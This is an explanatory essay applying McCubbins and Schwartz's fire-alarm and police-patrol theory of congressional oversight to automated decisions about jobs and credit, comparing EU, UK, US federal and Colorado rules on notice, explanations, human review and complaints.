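# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of decisions made by AI

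## The two kinds of oversight and what an alarm requires

Fire-alarm oversight and police-patrol oversight are two ways of checking on those who make decisions on someone else's behalf. Under police-patrol oversight, the overseer examines decisions on its own initiative, for example by inspection, audit or sampling. Under fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rules that let affected people and groups detect and report bad decisions, and acts when they do. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced these terms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article about how the United States Congress supervises federal agencies.

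Anyone who supervises decisions made by AI faces the same choice between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. The overseer may be a legislature, a regulator, a court or a public auditor. The operator is the public body or company that uses the system, such as an employer that sorts job applications with software. An AI-driven decision is a decision about a person that an automated system makes, or shapes enough to change the outcome. The affected person is the person whose situation the decision changes, whether or not they know it. Alarms require little work from the overseer, but they depend on people noticing that something harmed them, and people often cannot see that an AI system decided something about them, or why.

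### Why Congress seemed to neglect oversight

Congress writes statutes and leaves agencies to fill in the details. *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins's later restatement of the theory, treats this as a principal-agent problem. Congress, the principal, gives a task to an agency, its agent, because the agency has more expertise, and then struggles to make sure the agency does what Congress wanted. On this account, the principal loses out when the agent can act without asking first, the two want different things, and the principal has no effective check afterwards, such as oversight.

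By the early 1980s many observers thought Congress hardly bothered to oversee agencies. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, listed the usual evidence for this view: oversight hearings and public investigations were infrequent, Congress gave only perfunctory attention to agency appointments and budgets, and members often knew little about what agencies were doing. Scholars commonly called oversight "Congress's neglected function", a phrase that McGrath, in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, traces to a 1968 work by Bibby.

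Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes that warns against relying on it, lists three explanations for Congress's supposed neglect of oversight that the 1984 article disputed. They were that public policy had become too complex for Congress to supervise, that Congress wanted to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, and that Congress was too decentralized to give any oversight body real power. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had not neglected oversight, and that critics had looked for police patrols, found few, and overlooked the fire alarms.

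### Police patrols and fire alarms

The 1984 article describes police patrols as centralized, active and direct. Magazinnik's MIT lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, give the article's examples: reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, conducting field observations and holding hearings. In each case Congress looks for problems without knowing whether it will find any.

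In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives people the means to complain and then waits for them to do so. These means include access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decision in court, and help for scattered people who want to act together. Much of this comes from ordinary administrative law. McCubbins points to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to give notice that it is considering an issue, take comments from interested parties, explicitly address the evidence they present, connect that evidence to its decision, and publish how each member voted. A group that dislikes where the agency is heading can call its representative at any of these steps.

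Sometimes the alarm is a disaster. *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2016) describes how a House committee opened an investigation after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Congressional oversight then revealed that the agency in charge of offshore drilling had failed to balance raising revenue against safety and environmental protection, and a new law reorganized the agency. The alarm led to a remedy, but too late to prevent the explosion.

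McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want to be re-elected, and most of their reasons for expecting legislators to prefer alarms follow from that.

First, an alarm costs the overseer less than a patrol. A patrol takes staff time, much of it spent on decisions with nothing wrong with them, while an alarm leaves the monitoring to interest groups. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, define a fire alarm in a workplace as a reliable notice of bad performance that is free, or nearly free, to the boss. The cost moves to whoever keeps watch, whom they call the sentinel.

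Answering a complaint also earns a legislator a constituent's gratitude, whereas a patrol may find a problem that no voter cares about. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, quote the political scientist Morris Fiorina's critical description of a congressman who "piously denounces the evils of the bureaucracy", intervenes, and collects the votes. They also cite more recent research in which constituents rewarded legislators of either party for visible oversight.

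Complaints also direct attention to violations that matter to someone, whereas a patrol samples decisions and may spend a week on a technical breach that hurt nobody.

The last reason, taken from the students' notes on Wikisum, concerns vague statutes. Legislators often state their goals ambiguously, which makes violations hard for an inspector to recognize. Suppose a statute requires an agency to charge "reasonable" fees. An auditor reading the fee schedule cannot easily tell whether a $400 fee breaks the law. If a small haulier complains that the fee has put the firm out of business, Congress has a concrete case to judge, and in judging it works out what it meant by "reasonable".

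Alarms can also work without ringing. Cameron and Gordon note that an official who expects a complaint may behave well to avoid one, so an absence of complaints could mean that officials are behaving well. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded from arguments like these that the bureaucracy is in fact highly accountable to Congress.

McCubbins writes that legislators "do not pay a political price if that participation is not universal", because groups that fail to take part are unlikely to become an electoral force. The theory therefore explains why a legislator can be content with alarms even if they don't catch most wrongs, since a wrong that nobody complains about does the legislator no political harm. This gap may be tolerable when trade associations are fighting over a regulation, but it could be most of the problem for people who don't know that a computer turned them down.

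### How much Congress actually patrols

Later research suggests that Congress does a good deal more police-patrol oversight than claims of neglect implied, though scholars disagree about how much it does and how that has changed over time.

Aberbach (1991), in *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, found that congressional oversight had grown dramatically since the early 1970s. Committees were spending more of their time on hearings to review agencies, and their staff were actively gathering information on how programs ran. Wolfensberger's *Overseeing Oversight* summarizes a seminar during the 2000 presidential campaign at which Aberbach said that almost a third of committee meetings and hearings now went to oversight. That was a larger share than in earlier decades, although the total number of meetings had fallen. His account didn't match the experience of the practitioners on the panel. Senator Fred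 Thompson, who chaired the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, said that usually only he and the committee's senior Democrat came to its hearings. Aberbach conceded that the amount of oversight did not guarantee its quality.

More fundamentally, hearing counts can include many hearings that don't scrutinize any agency. For *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, MacDonald (2023) read the chair's opening statement in 365 randomly sampled hearings of the House Energy and Commerce Committee from 1969 to 2018. All were "non-legislative" hearings, which researchers often count as oversight. Scrutiny of an agency was the main purpose of about 46%, but about 45% involved none. One hearing from 1987–88, for example, was about why car insurance premiums had risen sharply, a matter no federal agency regulated. MacDonald also used the transcripts of more than 2,700 hearings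 and found that the committee's oversight began to fall in the mid to late 1980s, dropped sharply in 1995 and stayed low. These findings cover only one committee, although the 1995 staff cuts that MacDonald mentions affected every House committee.

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2018), in *Field Hearings and Congressional Oversight*, studied hearings held outside Washington, where members can watch a program in operation and question local officials, which is about as close as Congress comes to a literal patrol. These hearings became more common from the 1970s to the late 1980s and have declined since, as has the number of witnesses at each. Lewallen and colleagues count a hearing on a new policy problem as oversight and MacDonald does not, so their levels are not comparable, but both series start to fall at around the same time.

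Much oversight happens outside hearings. A former staffer told Selin and Moore that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." Selin and Moore obtained a list of the 6,248 documents that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, sent to the two committees with the broadest oversight duties over eleven two-year Congresses beginning in 1999. Such auditors' reports are police-patrol oversight, but studies that count only hearings miss them. The number of documents was also highest at the start of the period, and the committees came to rely on the office less.

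MacDonald and McGrath cite Aberbach, Balla and Deering (2013) and others for the view that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. But Kamarck argues in *A Congressional Oversight Office* that a polarized Congress has largely given up routine patrols in recent years. Both could be right, since most of the monitoring studies cover earlier decades. McGrath analyzed hearings from 1947 to 2006 and found that committees' oversight depended on their expertise and on how far their policy preferences were from the executive's, though only under certain conditions.

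In practice the two kinds of oversight overlap. In July 2019 the news organization ProPublica raised an alarm by exposing a secret Facebook group in which US border agents joked about migrants' deaths. A House committee then worked much as a patrol does, reviewing posts and emails and drawing on an inspector general's reports. According to Selin and Moore, the committee found that the border agency had known of the misconduct for years before the public did. The committee had the power to investigate throughout that time but had no reason to look there.

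### What an alarm requires

For a complaint to do the overseer's detecting, five things have to go right:

1. The person knows that someone, or something, made a decision about them.
2. They suspect that the decision was wrong.
3. They can tell who is responsible.
4. They find complaining worth the effort.
5. They reach someone who believes the complaint and acts on it.

In the setting that McCubbins and Schwartz studied, the law provides much of what an alarm requires. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies must give notice, so people know a decision is coming. They must also answer the evidence, which gives people something to find fault with, and record their votes, so people know whom to blame. The Act places none of these duties on a private company choosing whom to interview.

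McCubbins notes that taking part in agency proceedings is expensive and sees a benefit in that, because paying shows that a group is serious. He also describes how Congress can "stack the deck" by requiring elaborate procedures with strict tests of evidence, which favor those who can afford representation. A trade association facing a costly rule will pay, but a person who has lost the chance of one job interview has less at stake, no lawyer on retainer, and other applications to write.

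An overseer who receives a complaint may not believe it. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that those who raise alarms are by definition groups the decision affects, so an overseer has grounds to doubt them. Even an overseer who believes a complaint may not act on it. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists had explained the procedures for controlling agencies much better than they had explained when an individual legislator decides to step in.

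Each of these requirements reduces the alarm rate, which is the share of wrongful decisions that lead to a complaint reaching someone able to act on it. Suppose that 80% of wronged people know of the decision, 80% of those suspect it was wrong, 80% of those can tell who is responsible, 80% of those think a complaint worth making, and 80% of the complaints reach the right office. The alarm rate is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, before anyone decides whether to believe the complaints. The alarm rate also can't exceed the lowest of these shares. If only 5% of the people wronged know that a decision was made, their complaints can reveal at most 5% of the wrongs, however good the complaints office is.

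### Three kinds of invisibility

AI-driven decisions can fail these requirements in different ways, depending on what stays hidden. For example, a woman might be looking for work as a payroll clerk, and a company might use software to help it recruit.

In an **unseen decision**, the affected person does not know that anyone made a decision about them. For example, an advertising system may never show a woman an online job advertisement, or recruitment software may rank her CV so low in a database search that the recruiter never scrolls down to it. Either way she gets no rejection, because she never applied. The alarm fails at the first requirement, so it makes no difference whether she knows her rights, is angry about unfair hiring in general or is willing to complain.

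With an **unseen reason**, the person knows the outcome but not that an automated system produced it, or on what grounds. Suppose she does see the advertisement and applies. Two days later, she gets an email saying that the company has chosen other candidates. No human read her application. The software misread the dates on her CV and scored her as having no recent experience. She knows she was turned down, so the first requirement is met, but she has little cause to suspect a mistake. Most rejected applicants would assume that someone better got the job. Even if she suspects a mistake, she can't tell whether the fault lies with the employer, the firm that sold it the software, or a hurried recruiter. And since she can't estimate her chances of winning, she can't judge whether a complaint is worth her time.

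The operator usually writes that email, so it has some control over how easily an alarm can go off. In a related objection to the 1984 theory, described in Magazinnik's slides, the political scientist Rachel Potter argues that agencies respond to the procedures legislators create and use them to their own advantage. A company may leave explanations out of its rejection letters only to save trouble, but the effect on complaints is the same as if it meant to discourage them.

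An **unseen pattern** is harder to deal with. Each person may know their own outcome and the reason for it, but the wrong becomes visible only when someone compares many cases. Suppose the company tells the woman the full truth, which is that software rejected her because her CV shows a fourteen-month gap in employment. An employer might well prefer a clerk with recent practice, so she accepts the explanation and moves on.

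Suppose that 500 women and 500 men applied, that the two groups were equally well qualified, and that the software rejected 300 of the women and 200 of the men, largely because more of the women had taken time out to look after children. If it had rejected women at the same rate as men, another 100 women would have gone through. None of the 300 rejected women can tell from her own letter whether she is one of those 100. She knows about the decision and who made it, but she has no reason to suspect that it was unfair. Even if she did suspect it, she couldn't convince an overseer, because the evidence is in the other 999 applicants' files.

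The three kinds can overlap. If an advertising system shows payroll jobs mostly to men, the women it passes over never see those decisions. Even if each woman were told about the decision, she could not establish the pattern on her own.

There are three main responses to these problems. The first is to require operators to tell people that a system made or shaped a decision about them, on what grounds, and where to complain. The second is to rely on others to raise the alarm, such as advocacy organizations, journalists and the operator's own staff, on the view that many affected people will never notice the harm or find the time to complain. The third is for the overseer to examine the systems and test their decisions directly, whether or not anyone has complained. The overseer then takes on the work that McCubbins and Schwartz expected legislators to avoid.

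## The case for telling people about decisions so that they can complain

If complaints about AI-driven decisions fail because people lack information, a legislature can require operators to provide it, much as the Administrative Procedure Act already requires federal agencies to do. The overseer can then keep relying on complaints instead of guessing which of thousands of systems to inspect.

*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that consumers who can't see how a company reached a decision can't detect an error or discrimination in it, let alone challenge it. The paper is from BEUC, the umbrella body for more than 40 national consumer organizations in Europe, which writes that "a right to complain without actionable information is not effective." BEUC also expects disclosure to act as a deterrent, since a company that must disclose its criteria has a reason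 to drop the ones it could not defend in public.

Affected people also know things that an inspector does not. Suppose a bank's software refuses a man a loan because his credit record shows an unpaid phone bill. An inspector with full access to the software would find the bill and a rule that marks people down for unpaid bills, and neither would look wrong. But the man knows that the bill belongs to the previous tenant of his flat. His complaint may also help others. If the credit agency matched the bill to him by address alone, it has probably made the same mistake with many people. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly argues that a challenge to one decision by a government system can uncover systemic errors.

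Kaminski and Urban (2021) make the legal version of this argument in *The Right to Contest AI*. They start from due process, the principle that someone facing a serious decision should have notice of it and a chance to answer, and adapt it to private companies that make many decisions quickly. US proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right to contest decisions. They looked at schemes that already handle disputes in bulk, such as the US law on credit-card billing errors. These schemes differ in whether the law fixes the steps and deadlines in advance, and in whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right. The second difference matters for fire-alarm oversight because a person who has a procedure but no standard to appeal to may get a hearing and still lose without being given a reason.

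### Notice that a system is in use

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires operators to tell people about certain automated decisions, whether the data came from the person or from somewhere else. The duty covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may therefore have no duty to tell people if its staff make the final decision.

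The EU's AI Act goes further. Under Article 26(11), an organization that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. The list, in Annex III, includes hiring software. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, points out that it also includes systems that score individuals' creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud.

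Nobody has to give this notice yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). There is also a grace period for systems already on the market by then, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the Act applies to those systems only if someone significantly changes their design. A bank that installs a scoring system in mid-2027 could run it for years without having to give applicants the AI Act's notice.

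Colorado passed a broad law on AI-driven decisions in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and in May the state replaced it with a new law (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*). The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). An operator will have to give clear and conspicuous notice before it uses software to materially influence a decision about someone's job, home, credit or similar opportunity. A link or a posted notice close to the transaction is enough.

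### A statement of reasons

People who are refused something need to know why. Article 15 of the GDPR lets them ask an operator for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. In two cases, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much about who must provide this information and what it must contain.

In the first case, a German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about the data it had used, it gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Lenders generally do not know the factors or weights, so on SCHUFA's view of the law, the company that made the decision could not have explained the score behind it.

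The CJEU (2023) rejected that view. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The credit agency therefore owes the explanation, and the applicant has someone to hold responsible, which an alarm requires.

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. She learned almost nothing from this answer, and the Austrian court thought it was also contrary to the facts, since the information she received suggested that she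 was creditworthy.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither the formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that a company could tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. An applicant might learn, for example, that three years at the same address instead of one would have been enough. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever giving it would compromise a trade secret.

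Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a human made the decision using the system's output, but not where other EU law already provides the same right. Its starting date is less clear than that of the notice duty. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which generally applies from 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is postponed, so a company that receives a request today could plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

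Colorado will require operators to give people a statement within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The statement must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and explain how to request more information, such as the software's name and the types and sources of personal data it used. The statute does not expressly require the operator to give reasons for the decision. Unless the attorney general's rules require them, an applicant could learn that software scored her application without learning why the score was low.

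### Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions about a person that software makes alone, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the operator must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. The EU's Court of Justice noted in the SCHUFA case that the prohibition applies whether or not any individual invokes it, so a regulator can enforce it without a complaint.

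The UK has moved away from the EU's rule, which forbids most significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, generally permits them and keeps the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. But operators must tell people about these decisions, consider their comments, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The UK therefore relies more heavily than the EU on fire-alarm oversight, because it expects people to object to bad decisions.

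Colorado's statute is unusually specific about what a review involves. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. But operators have to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's new rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, require businesses, with some exceptions, to let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it.

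Review inside the company can correct one person's case quickly and cheaply, but it may also keep the overseer from learning about the problem. If a bank quietly approves the loan for each customer who points out a wrong phone bill, those customers have no reason to go to the regulator, and the bank can keep using a system that makes the same mistake with others. Colorado's requirement that operators keep compliance records for three years helps only if someone asks to see them.

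### Complaint to a regulator

Under the GDPR, people can complain to a data protection authority and challenge its decision in court. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of that Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also polices product safety. BEUC wants official guidelines to link this to the right to an explanation in Article 86, so that consumers can ask for an explanation first and then complain if it suggests a breach. It also wants companies to send explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request.

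BEUC hopes these explanations will reveal, for instance, that a company used biased data or that nobody effectively supervised the system. But Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a company that neglected supervision is unlikely to say so in a letter to the person it turned down. Guidelines could make the letters more useful, but they probably couldn't get companies to admit such failures.

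Since June 2026, the UK's 2025 Act has also required operators to run a procedure for data protection complaints and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

In Colorado, people who think an operator has broken the new law can complain only to the attorney general, since the law gives them no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the operator 60 days to fix the problem before bringing a case. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law could generate far more complaints than one part-time employee could read.

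The department has also said that it will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this statement doesn't bind the department, so businesses can't rely on it when planning. The statement may not reassure people with ordinary complaints either, since their cases could fall outside that focus.

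Even people who know and use their rights can wait years. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018. The regulator rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The Austrian phone customer won her case in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce the judgment when the CJEU answered the Austrian court's questions in 2025. Few people would persist that long over €10 a month, although her persistence benefits later applicants.

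### One refused loan under two legal systems

Suppose the man with the wrong phone bill lives in Frankfurt and applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank gets a poor score for him from a credit agency, and its software refuses him the loan.

The bank must tell him about the refusal. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states must apply from 20 November 2026, it must also tell him that it assessed him by automated means and that he can ask for a human assessment. If it relied on a credit database, it must identify the database. He can then use Article 15 of the GDPR to ask the agency for a copy of his data and an explanation of the score. If the agency follows the CJEU's suggestion, he learns that he would have passed without the phone bill. He can ask the agency to correct the record, complain to the data protection authority if it refuses, and ask the bank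 to reconsider.

Now suppose that he lives in Ohio. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives the lender 30 days from his completed application to notify him of its decision. If the lender refuses him, it must give him an adverse-action notice that states specific reasons or tells him that he can ask for them. Because the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose the score. He can get the report free and dispute errors in it. Slides from Columbia University list both of these rights, along with a right, in some circumstances, to learn the key factors behind a score.

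The American system handles this mistake about as well as the European one, and perhaps faster, because he gets the agency's name and the main reasons early. He opens the report, sees the phone bill and disputes it.

The two systems differ when the data are right but the judgment is bad. Suppose the software marked him down for changing jobs twice in a year, even though each move had brought a raise. In Frankfurt he can explain this and ask a person to look again, but in Ohio he has no general federal right to a human review. He could sue if he thought the lender had discriminated unlawfully, but he would probably need to know how it treated other applicants.

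| | EU | US federal law | Added by Colorado from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an automated system | Lender must disclose it | No general duty to disclose it | Lender must disclose it before use and after a refusal |
| Reasons | Explanation on request | Specific reasons, in the notice or on request | Description of the software's role |
| Wrong data | Copy and correction | Free report and dispute | Correction of facts, but not of scores |
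| Human review | Yes, on request | No general right | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Data protection authority and courts | Federal agencies and courts | Attorney general only |

A lender in Colorado can use its federal notice to meet the state's disclosure rules if the notice also contains what the state requires. This might mean adding one paragraph about the software and how to ask for a review.

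### Do notices and explanations work?

Many people will not read a notice. Wu connects US credit disclosure laws to a belief that consumers can look after themselves once markets are transparent. That belief is somewhat harder to hold when the notice is a link at the bottom of an application form. The applicant wants the flat or the job, nothing has gone wrong yet, and even if they learn that software will help to decide, there is nothing obvious for them to do about it.

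Defenders of notice can answer that a letter explaining a refusal reaches people when they have a reason to read it. An overseer also doesn't need every recipient to read it. If a fault in a lender's software causes it to wrongly refuse 1,000 people, and only 2% spot the mistake in the explanation and complain, the regulator still receives 20 complaints about the same fault. This argument supports explanations after a decision better than notices before it. It also assumes that operators send the letters, and New York City's notice rule for hiring software showed that operators can't be relied on to comply.

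A letter that people read may still be too vague to use, as with Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting". Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that even a clear explanation is not enough if the person has no evidence to test it with. A woman who learns that a lender refused her for "insufficient credit history" can't check whether the software assessed her history correctly or treated similar applicants the same way.

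Stewart gathered 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, as Stewart acknowledges, and one researcher did all the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so "access to evidence" may partly measure how strong a case was to begin with. The figures are weak support for the idea that the cases that now fail would succeed with evidence.

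The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling answers part of this objection, because companies must now describe what they actually did with a person's data, and a statement of which changes would have altered the result is hard to write in generic terms. But applicants still have to trust that the company's account is accurate. The Austrian court's expert wanted the applicant in that case to have the formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores that the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the explanation. The CJEU did not give applicants a general right to that much information. Stewart proposes letting people submit altered inputs to the system to see whether the outcome changes, so that they could check the explanation without seeing the company's code.

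Better notices also cost more. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA 2026) told Colorado that one member expected to spend over $200,000 to comply for a type of employment decision it makes only 10 to 15 times a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. But this is one company's estimate of the cost of a rule it opposes, AFSA chose the example to make its point, and much of the cost would not recur. For a lender that refuses 100,000 people a year, a similar sum would be about $2 per refusal.

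The most serious legal weakness is that if a law covers only decisions that software makes alone, an employer or bank can have a clerk approve each refusal and claim that the law does not apply. The word "solely" in Article 22 has "long been a concern", according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. California's rules have a similar gap because they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside them if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

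In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated the credit score as the decision because lenders almost always followed a poor score. It warned that a narrower reading of the law would risk circumvention and leave a gap in people's protection. This reasoning is easiest to apply when one company makes the score and another acts on it, but it is less clear how far it extends when a bank calculates its own scores and its own staff sign the refusals. Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that a token human gesture does not count as human involvement, and the test in the UK's 2025 Act is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

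These tests depend on facts that nobody outside the bank can see, such as whether the clerk studied the file for twenty minutes or clicked "approve" after four seconds. A bank that wrongly concludes its clerks' involvement is meaningful will send no notice, and without one the applicant has no reason to challenge that conclusion.

Newer laws deal with this by dropping the word "solely". The AI Act's notice duty covers systems that merely assist with a decision, and Colorado's law covers software that "materially influences" one. Lobbying has shifted to the new wording. Crenshaw asked Colorado to narrow a presumption about when software has had such influence, while EPIC, a privacy organization, joined two other groups in asking for stronger rules. The wider test still seems better for the applicant, because a company can more easily have a human sign a decision than show that a ranking it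 paid for made no difference to the outcome.

### What each person can and cannot learn

Notice of an unseen decision works if the operator knows whom it passed over and can reach them. A recruiter whose software ranked a woman's CV low in a database has her email address and could tell her. An employer whose job advertisement never appeared on her screen probably doesn't know that she exists. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that target job advertisements, so an employer may owe her notice from December 2027, but it is hard to see how the employer would deliver it. Colorado's law excludes advertising altogether. She could send requests under Article 15 of the GDPR, but she would first have to suspect something and guess which company to ask.

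The case for explaining decisions is strongest when people can't see the reasons for them. If software misread the dates on the woman's CV, a letter giving the specific reasons for the decision lets her spot the error in seconds, because she knows her work history better than any inspector could. The letter also includes the employer's name and instructions for requesting a review. Most of the remaining problems come from vague letters and from operators who think the rules don't apply to them, and better drafting and enforcement could reduce both.

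A letter about one person's case cannot reveal a pattern across many cases. An employer could follow every rule described above, and the woman with the gap in her CV could still be unaware that its software rejected women more often than equally qualified men. A human reviewer who reopened her file would not discover this either, because the reviewer would see the same gap in the same CV.

She could ask for the other applicants' files, but those contain their personal data. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, a company that objects on those grounds must give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for groups to have the right to contest AI systems, and the GDPR already allows certain non-profit organizations to complain on people's behalf. But a group still has to learn that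 there is something to contest. The UK's data protection regulator has audited recruitment software for unfair patterns of this kind without waiting for a rejected applicant to suspect one.

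## The case for relying on organisations, journalists and insiders

The woman whom the software rejected for the gap in her CV may never learn that something was wrong, but others could still raise the alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz expected interest groups to do much of the watching. For AI-driven decisions, an advocacy organization might hear from other rejected applicants, a reporter might test the software, or an engineer at the company that built it might tell a regulator how it behaves.

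These substitutes may also see many cases at once, which lets them detect patterns that a single case wouldn't reveal. The overseer needs only one good report about a faulty system, not one from each person it wronged. If 20 employees of a software company know that its product rejects women more often than equally qualified men, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real employees don't decide independently, though, and an employer that fires one of them may deter the other 19 from reporting it.

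### Organizations that complain on people's behalf

Edwards and Veale's *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) describes two kinds of complaint that organizations can bring under Article 80 of the GDPR. Every member state must let a person authorize an organization to complain, go to court and collect compensation for them. This spares the person the legal work, but they still have to notice a breach and find an organization willing to help. Member states may also let organizations act without anyone's authorization, so a group could monitor a whole industry and pursue breaches that no customer had spotted. Edwards and Veale expected Germany to adopt this option. The UK government was unwilling to adopt it and, after pressure in Parliament, agreed only to review the question.

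They found this odd, because the UK already has "super-complaints", which let designated organisations raise a consumer or financial problem with a regulator on behalf of a whole group. Under the AI Act, both organisations and individuals can complain. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, has set up a complaint tool that both can use, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. But the tool accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office alone oversees, so a complaint about an employer's hiring software would usually have to go to a national authority.

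Organizations can also go to court. Dutch civil rights groups sued their government over SyRI, a system that looked for benefits fraud, and a court ordered the government to stop using it because it violated the right to privacy. The case is one of 40 that Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined in *The Fall of an Algorithm*.

An organisation can detect a pattern only if it gets enough cases. For the payroll job, the software rejected 300 of 500 women and 200 of 500 men. If a trade union persuaded a random tenth of each group to share their results, it could expect about 30 rejections among 50 women and 20 among 50 men. Even if the software treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. In practice the sample would also be skewed, because people with a grievance are more likely to reply. The union would have grounds for a complaint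 but not proof, though a regulator that took the complaint seriously could ask the employer for the other 900 results.

The union would probably struggle to get them without a regulator's help. Edwards and Veale argue that organizations need some access to a system's training data, inputs, outputs and models to establish a breach, and that courts have been reluctant to order it. In 2018 they knew of no reported UK case in which a court had made anyone disclose a decision-support system's source code to the other side. They suggested secure facilities, like those where national statistics offices let outside researchers analyze confidential data. An organization could examine a model there without taking away the company's code or anyone's personal details.

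### Testing from outside

Journalists and researchers can sometimes test a system without the operator's permission. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes several methods, including sending a website repeated queries under different conditions and creating fake accounts with different characteristics to compare how the site treats them. Comparing accounts that differ in only one trait is close to a matched-pair test, in which a tester sends the same decision-maker two applications alike in all but one trait. It can also reveal decisions that the people affected cannot see. For example, a researcher with one male and one female account could find that the site shows advertisements for payroll jobs only to the male account. No woman could learn this from her own screen.

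Outside tests have also corrected official ones. The US government's standards institute had regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy varied between demographic groups. In 2018 an independent study called Gender Shades measured differences by race and gender in commercial products. When the institute then checked for demographic differences, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use this history to argue that audit policy should make room for third parties. It is a good argument for outsiders even where an overseer already runs patrols, since the institute's regular tests were patrols and had missed these differences.

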